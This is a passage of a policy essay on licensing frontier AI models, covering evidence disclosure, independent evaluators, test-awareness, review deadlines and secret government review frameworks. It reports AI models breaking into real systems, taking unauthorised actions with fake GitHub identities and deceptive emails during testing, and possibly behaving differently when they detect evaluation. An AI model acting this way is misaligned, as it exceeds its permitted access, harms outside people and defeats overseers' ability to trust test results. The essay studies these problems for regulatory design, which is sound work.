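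Anthropic did disclose things that made it look bad. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists, among others, an episode in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and another in which agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. But such candour depends on the company's choice, and a company can omit evidence without knowing that it exists. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth only after it began assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the first search had missed. Preparing the evidence for outside review therefore improved it before METR had read any of it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and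 found no others as serious.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from the developer's staff, who have to judge how much they may say. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

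The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

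The public record does not show who is right. A company may legitimately punish an employee who leaks secrets, even to an evaluator, and the researchers have an interest in their own account. Either way, employees who cannot tell which rule their colleagues broke will probably say less to the next evaluator. California's whistleblower law gives them little help, because it protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but does not clearly cover conversations with an evaluator the company has hired.

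### Why AI tests are easy to misread

A developer can improve a model's score on a known test without making it safer, by training on similar questions or by trying many versions and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately entered 27 versions of its models in a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. The ranking measured user preference rather than safety, but selecting the best of 27 versions would inflate a safety score in the same way. Developers may also inflate scores unintentionally. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

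Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Volkswagen wrote software that detected official emissions tests and turned the cars' pollution controls fully on only during them. American officials certified the cars, but in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove some of them on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. An AI model might learn to do something similar in training without anyone programming it to, and its developer could then honestly report good results.

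METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to sabotage the company. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought several supporting claims were weak. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have undermined the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists the same limitation. Awareness of a test does not always make a model look safer. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the models attacked real systems after the developer had told them they were in a simulation without internet access.

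A licensing official would face these difficulties too. Cotra argues that outsiders cannot yet "verify" or "audit" companies' claims in the usual sense, because the science of measuring whether AI could escape human control is too young to have settled methods for checking them.

### Remedies

Registering a test in advance prevents a developer from choosing the result it likes best. US law requires companies to list most drug trials in a public registry and name the main outcome. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials funded by a US government institute, mostly of heart disease treatments. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration became standard, only 2 of 25 did. Treatments that were easy to improve may have run out over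 the same period, so registration probably explains only part of the fall.

An AI developer could register a test with the regulator in advance, stating how many volunteers it will use, which version of the model it will test and what result would count as failure. But the developer could still run the test privately first and register it only if the model passes. To prevent this, the law could require the developer to log every run of a registered test, including runs on earlier versions.

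A reviewer can also keep its own tests secret, as *Certified Safe* proposes for part of the evaluation. This makes it harder to train for the exact questions, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers may see them as they arrive. The reviewer then has to replace the questions regularly or run the model on computers that the developer does not control. Secrecy also makes it harder for an applicant to challenge a refusal, so an appeal body would need to see the questions. Secret tests would not have caught Volkswagen, whose software recognised the testing procedure itself, so officials also need evidence from ordinary use.

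Independent evaluators help most when the developer does not control their income. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we cannot tell which change mattered most.

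Anthropic has moved part of the way towards such a system. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results. It said that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and can choose others later. A law could have a public body assign them, although few organisations can yet do these evaluations. It could also protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith, and set clear rules for how employees and evaluators handle secrets.

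The most direct remedy for a safety file that deliberately leaves out bad results is a duty to report them. Since 1976 American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly if they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. Many did not, and when the agency offered to limit the fines in the 1990s, companies handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. The law must also require the tests, since otherwise a company can avoid having bad results to report by not testing.

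Enforcement matters as much as the wording. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due in the American registry. Only 41% had reported within the legal deadline of one year, and the government had not yet fined anyone for missing it. An AI regulator would have far fewer developers to watch. It could also require them to publish redacted evidence in full after a fixed delay. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the information might help its rivals, but for most technical details that reason weakens as newer models replace old ones.

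## Whether a reviewer can decide well, quickly and without favour

A licensing official has to judge a developer's evidence, however complete it is. The official must understand what the tests mean, decide while the model is still worth releasing, and hold every applicant to the same standard. Agencies that license other products have often struggled to do this. In 2026 the US government began reviewing frontier models using criteria it has not published.

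### Standards for a model with no fixed use

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written in late 2023 by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether the US government could implement four kinds of AI rule: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The group, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford University, separates technical feasibility (whether anyone knows how to do what the rule requires) from institutional feasibility (whether an agency has the people and powers to enforce it). They conclude that problems of both kinds may make it nearly impossible for licensing to reduce the risks of general-purpose models.

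Their main technical objection is that a test before sale works best when it resembles how people will use the product. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no particular task, so officials do not know which situations to imitate. This is a strong argument against a licence that certifies a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against a licence limited to a few named dangers, such as help with pathogens or cyberattacks, because testers can at least design tasks around those.

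The FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, the first in 1995, so officials can review AI with a narrow purpose. Updates are harder to review. The agency has begun to accept "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and can then make them without applying again. Guha and colleagues note that these plans cover limited updates over time, but not a move to a different setting or a new group of patients. Customers of frontier developers use models in new settings and with new groups of people every day.

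The Stanford group also expected the number of models needing a licence to outgrow what an agency could handle, because the methods are public and small models keep catching up with large ones. That has not been a problem so far for laws that apply only above 10^26 operations, although a threshold based on computing power may eventually miss dangerous small models. Guha and colleagues also doubted that language models gave bioweapon makers much that they could not find in a library. Anthropic's tests of Mythos have since provided stronger evidence of danger, at least for hacking.

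### The people who would do the reviewing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be the obvious starting point for an American licensing agency. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It then tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A reviewer should be able to question the people who built a model, but a reviewer with few experts of its own may have to accept their answers without checking them.

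Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for 50 specialists and leave nothing for computers. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical staff even with more money. The public also now learns less from CAISI, because administration officials told the agency to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo.

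The UK AI Security Institute is much bigger, with a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its record in July 2026 shows that official testing can itself be dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key safety filters to measure their hacking ability. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets.

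Britain's institute tests models only with the developers' consent. The EU AI Office can demand access, but it probably has fewer specialist testers than the British institute. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy officials who work on other parts of the AI Act. It can also appoint outside experts.

An agency short of specialists tends to hand the work of review back to the applicant. The Federal Aviation Administration, whose procedure *Certified Safe* adapts for AI, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software pushed their noses down. An international panel of aviation regulators later found that the agency had not been sufficiently aware of how that software worked. Although the aircraft had formal approval, the review of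 its flight-control software was close to self-assessment.

### Massachusetts and Apple

American states have long used "merit review", under which a state securities regulator can refuse an offering of shares because the terms are unfair or the investment too risky, even if the company has described it accurately. In December 1980 Apple first offered shares to the public at $22, roughly 90 times its yearly earnings per share. Massachusetts considered this too risky and barred the sale of the shares to its residents. The shares rose by almost a third on their first day, and Apple later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

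A favourite story among opponents of licensing, Massachusetts's decision to block Apple's 1980 share offering, is less one-sided than it looks. By the middle of 1982 the shares had fallen to about half the offer price. Someone who bought in 1980 and sold at the end of 1997 would have gained about 20% in 17 years, before dividends. The state's rule of thumb about price and earnings was reasonable, but past earnings were a poor guide to Apple. People also remember this case because Apple succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the worthless offerings that merit review stopped.

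In 1996 Congress ended merit review for shares listed on the main national exchanges but kept the SEC's disclosure rules. Officials could not easily demonstrate that their judgments had helped, even in securities regulation, where prices show within a few years whether an investment did well.

An AI regulator would get much less feedback. Suppose officials approve 40 models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 67% chance that none of them does (0.99^40), and the officials would then look competent even if 1% was far too high a risk to accept. Because it would be too late if they waited for enough disasters to measure the risk, they would need to learn from near misses and from tests that other people repeat.

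### How long review takes

From 1986 to 1992, the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug application, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge companies fees, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its reviews, later set at ten months for standard applications and six for urgent ones. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. The researchers who compiled these figures thought the FDA might have saved some of that time by accepting less evidence.

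The deadlines may also have made some decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), found that approvals bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn later for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious warning label, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

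FDA staff replied that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected some of their data but stood by the finding, and a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern. Difficult applications may take longer and so end up near the deadline, but the 2012 study also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion, when reviewers would settle their doubts.

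Deadlines don't guarantee speed either. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an export licence application in the 2023 fiscal year. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, in what one official called the longest backlog in more than 30 years. Its sources blamed turmoil inside the agency. The rules still set a 90-day limit, but an applicant doesn't get a licence by default when BIS misses it.

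Developers release frontier models much faster than most agencies make decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, then GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and, by September, Astra. That is about one release every 75 days from one company.

| Review | Time | OpenAI releases in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 0.2 |
| US framework, maximum | 30 days | 0.4 |
| Export licence, average in fiscal 2023 | 38 days | 0.5 |
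| Export licence, normal limit | 90 days | 1.2 |
| Standard drug application, median in 2018 | 10.1 months | 4 |
| Drug application, median from 1986 to 1992 | 2.8 years | 14 |

A review as long as drug approval would be far too slow for a product with such a short life cycle, but a one-month review is feasible if the agency has enough staff. Suppose a team finishes one review a month and receives 16 applications a year. The backlog grows by four models a year, so after two years a new applicant waits eight months for its review to start. Hiring a few more reviewers would prevent this delay.

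Officials can also save time by starting the review early. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the limited release, which is probably one reason the later delay was short. Under the federal framework, by contrast, officials have encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible. This lets officials test almost exactly what the public will get, but most of the review time delays the release.

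### Whether AI could make review cheaper

Developers' own models may reduce the cost of regulation. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of the work that AI laws require, such as running evaluations, reporting the results, watching for incidents and notifying officials. Frazier is generally sceptical of new AI rules, while O'Keefe co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, so the paper is partly an attempt to find common ground.

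One proposal is an "automatability trigger". A legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI tools could bring the cost of complying below a stated level. Small companies would benefit most, because they have no compliance department to absorb the cost. A regulator could also treat proper use of such tools as evidence that a company had complied.

O'Keefe and Frazier add that the idea works best if the government automates its side too. Otherwise developers could produce applications in minutes and the same few officials would have to read them. US environmental review shows how far paperwork can grow. They cite one official estimate that the average federal environmental impact statement took 1,675 days to complete, more than four and a half years.

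The savings would be smaller for the most important parts of a safety review than for paperwork. An AI system cannot speed up a trial in which human volunteers attempt a laboratory task, and changing an unsafe product can stay expensive even if reports become cheap. A reviewer that relies on one model to check another also has to know that the checker is reliable, especially if the applicant built both. Models able to do most of a safety team's work may already be dangerous, so the trigger could bring the rule into force too late for catastrophic risks. The trigger suits reporting duties much better than it suits licensing.

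### Favour for large developers

Guha and colleagues fear that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, and they compare it with the drug industry, where the median cost of bringing a new product to market has been $985 million. Most of that money pays for research and trials rather than the application. A licence fee would matter little to a company that already spends billions on training. A delay would matter more, and it might well be longer for a newcomer whose staff have never met the officials.

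Established firms can have an advantage without having captured the regulator. Carpenter showed in a 2004 model of drug approval that the first companies to treat a disease can get faster decisions even if the agency has no wish to favour them, because patients press hardest for the first treatment. When a regulator publishes its criteria and decisions, outsiders can at least check whether similar applicants received similar treatment, but they cannot check this in the American review of frontier models.

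#### The unpublished framework

On 4 August 2026, White House staff presented the framework for reviewing advanced models to a small group of companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

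Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Nolan reports that smaller laboratories and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the companies that were consulted. Leaving open models out of the review spares their developers the delay but also denies them the government's endorsement.

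More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text and legal basis, and the names of the participating companies, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

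This secrecy prevents new companies from preparing for the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether similar models were treated alike. A licensing statute would fix much of this. US law generally forbids an agency to penalise people under a general rule that it should have published but did not, whereas a voluntary framework formally penalises nobody. Congress would probably still let officials classify the tests, and some of that secrecy is justified because a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers.

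#### The release of GPT-5.6

In June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback.

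The wide release followed on 9 July. The 13-day delay did only modest harm, and OpenAI had planned about two more weeks of testing anyway. But officials also decided which customers got a more powerful tool before their competitors, and they never said how they chose. A security company left off the list was given no reason that it could challenge, and it had no one to appeal to.

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default". A White House official denied that there had been any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". On that account, there was no decision for a court to review. Statutory licensing would produce a formal decision that the applicant could contest. It would also remove OpenAI's legal right to refuse, although that right meant little in practice two weeks after the Fable 5 order.

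#### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose under powers that Congress had set out in statute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' Pentagon work. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that no American company had been given this designation before.

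The department relied on two statutes with separate routes to court, so Anthropic had to sue twice. In California, a federal judge suspended one designation on 26 March and ruled in August that it violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public comments about the safe use of AI. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) summarises the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the department had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

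The rulings concern different statutes, so they do not formally contradict each other. But one judge saw retaliation in the same dispute where two others saw a security judgment that the department was entitled to make. A written legal standard therefore protects a company only to the extent that it is specific and a court is willing to test the government's reasons.

A licence law that let officials refuse any model posing "a national-security risk" would share this weakness. It would also threaten more of a developer's business, since the designation affected military work while a refusal would stop every sale. A statutory licence would reduce arbitrary power only if it replaced the informal powers and limited the grounds for refusal. If Congress left export controls and designations available, officials who disliked a company would have one more way to hurt it.

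### Remedies

The standard for refusing a licence should be public, even when officials keep the test questions secret. A law could list the dangers that justify a refusal and the level of ability that counts as dangerous. If officials then refused a licence for another reason, such as the company's politics or its turning down a military contract, they would have to explain the decision as a departure from the list.

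The agency should give written reasons with its decision. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it did not receive a determination in the supply-chain case, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The June letter about Fable 5 gave no specific details. A developer that does not know the objection cannot fix the model or contest the finding. The agency could give the developer the full reasons in confidence and publish a redacted version, so that later applicants can see how it treats similar cases.

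The rules should state what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline, and that should depend on whether the release can be undone. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer could be allowed to release it after 30 days without a decision, because officials could still order it switched off. If the weights will be openly released, the case should instead go to a senior panel that has to decide within, say, two weeks. To avoid the last-minute approvals that Carpenter and colleagues found, the rules could allow reviewers one extension if they explain in writing what they still need to learn. Congress could pay for enough reviewers with a levy on large developers, as New York will, though an agency funded by a few companies would have to guard against favouring them.

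Appeals have to be fast to be useful. The Washington court ruled almost seven months after Anthropic received notice of the designation, and in about that time OpenAI released four models. A standing panel with security clearances and technical advisers could see the secret tests and hear an appeal against a refusal within two or three weeks. The ordinary courts could settle questions of law later. The panel should also hear complaints from customers and rival developers about favourable treatment, since a company that received a favour will not appeal against it.

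Finally, full review should be reserved for the riskiest models. In the example of 16 applications a year, suppose that ten are updates within limits the agency has already approved, much as the FDA approves plans for changes to medical devices in advance. The same team could then spend two months on each of the other six without building a backlog. Guha and colleagues suggest trying supervised testing schemes before licensing begins, which would help officials learn where to set those limits. If developers decided whether their own models needed full review, they would have an incentive to choose the lighter review, just as they now have an incentive to conclude that a rule does not apply. Officials should therefore run their own short screening test on every update.
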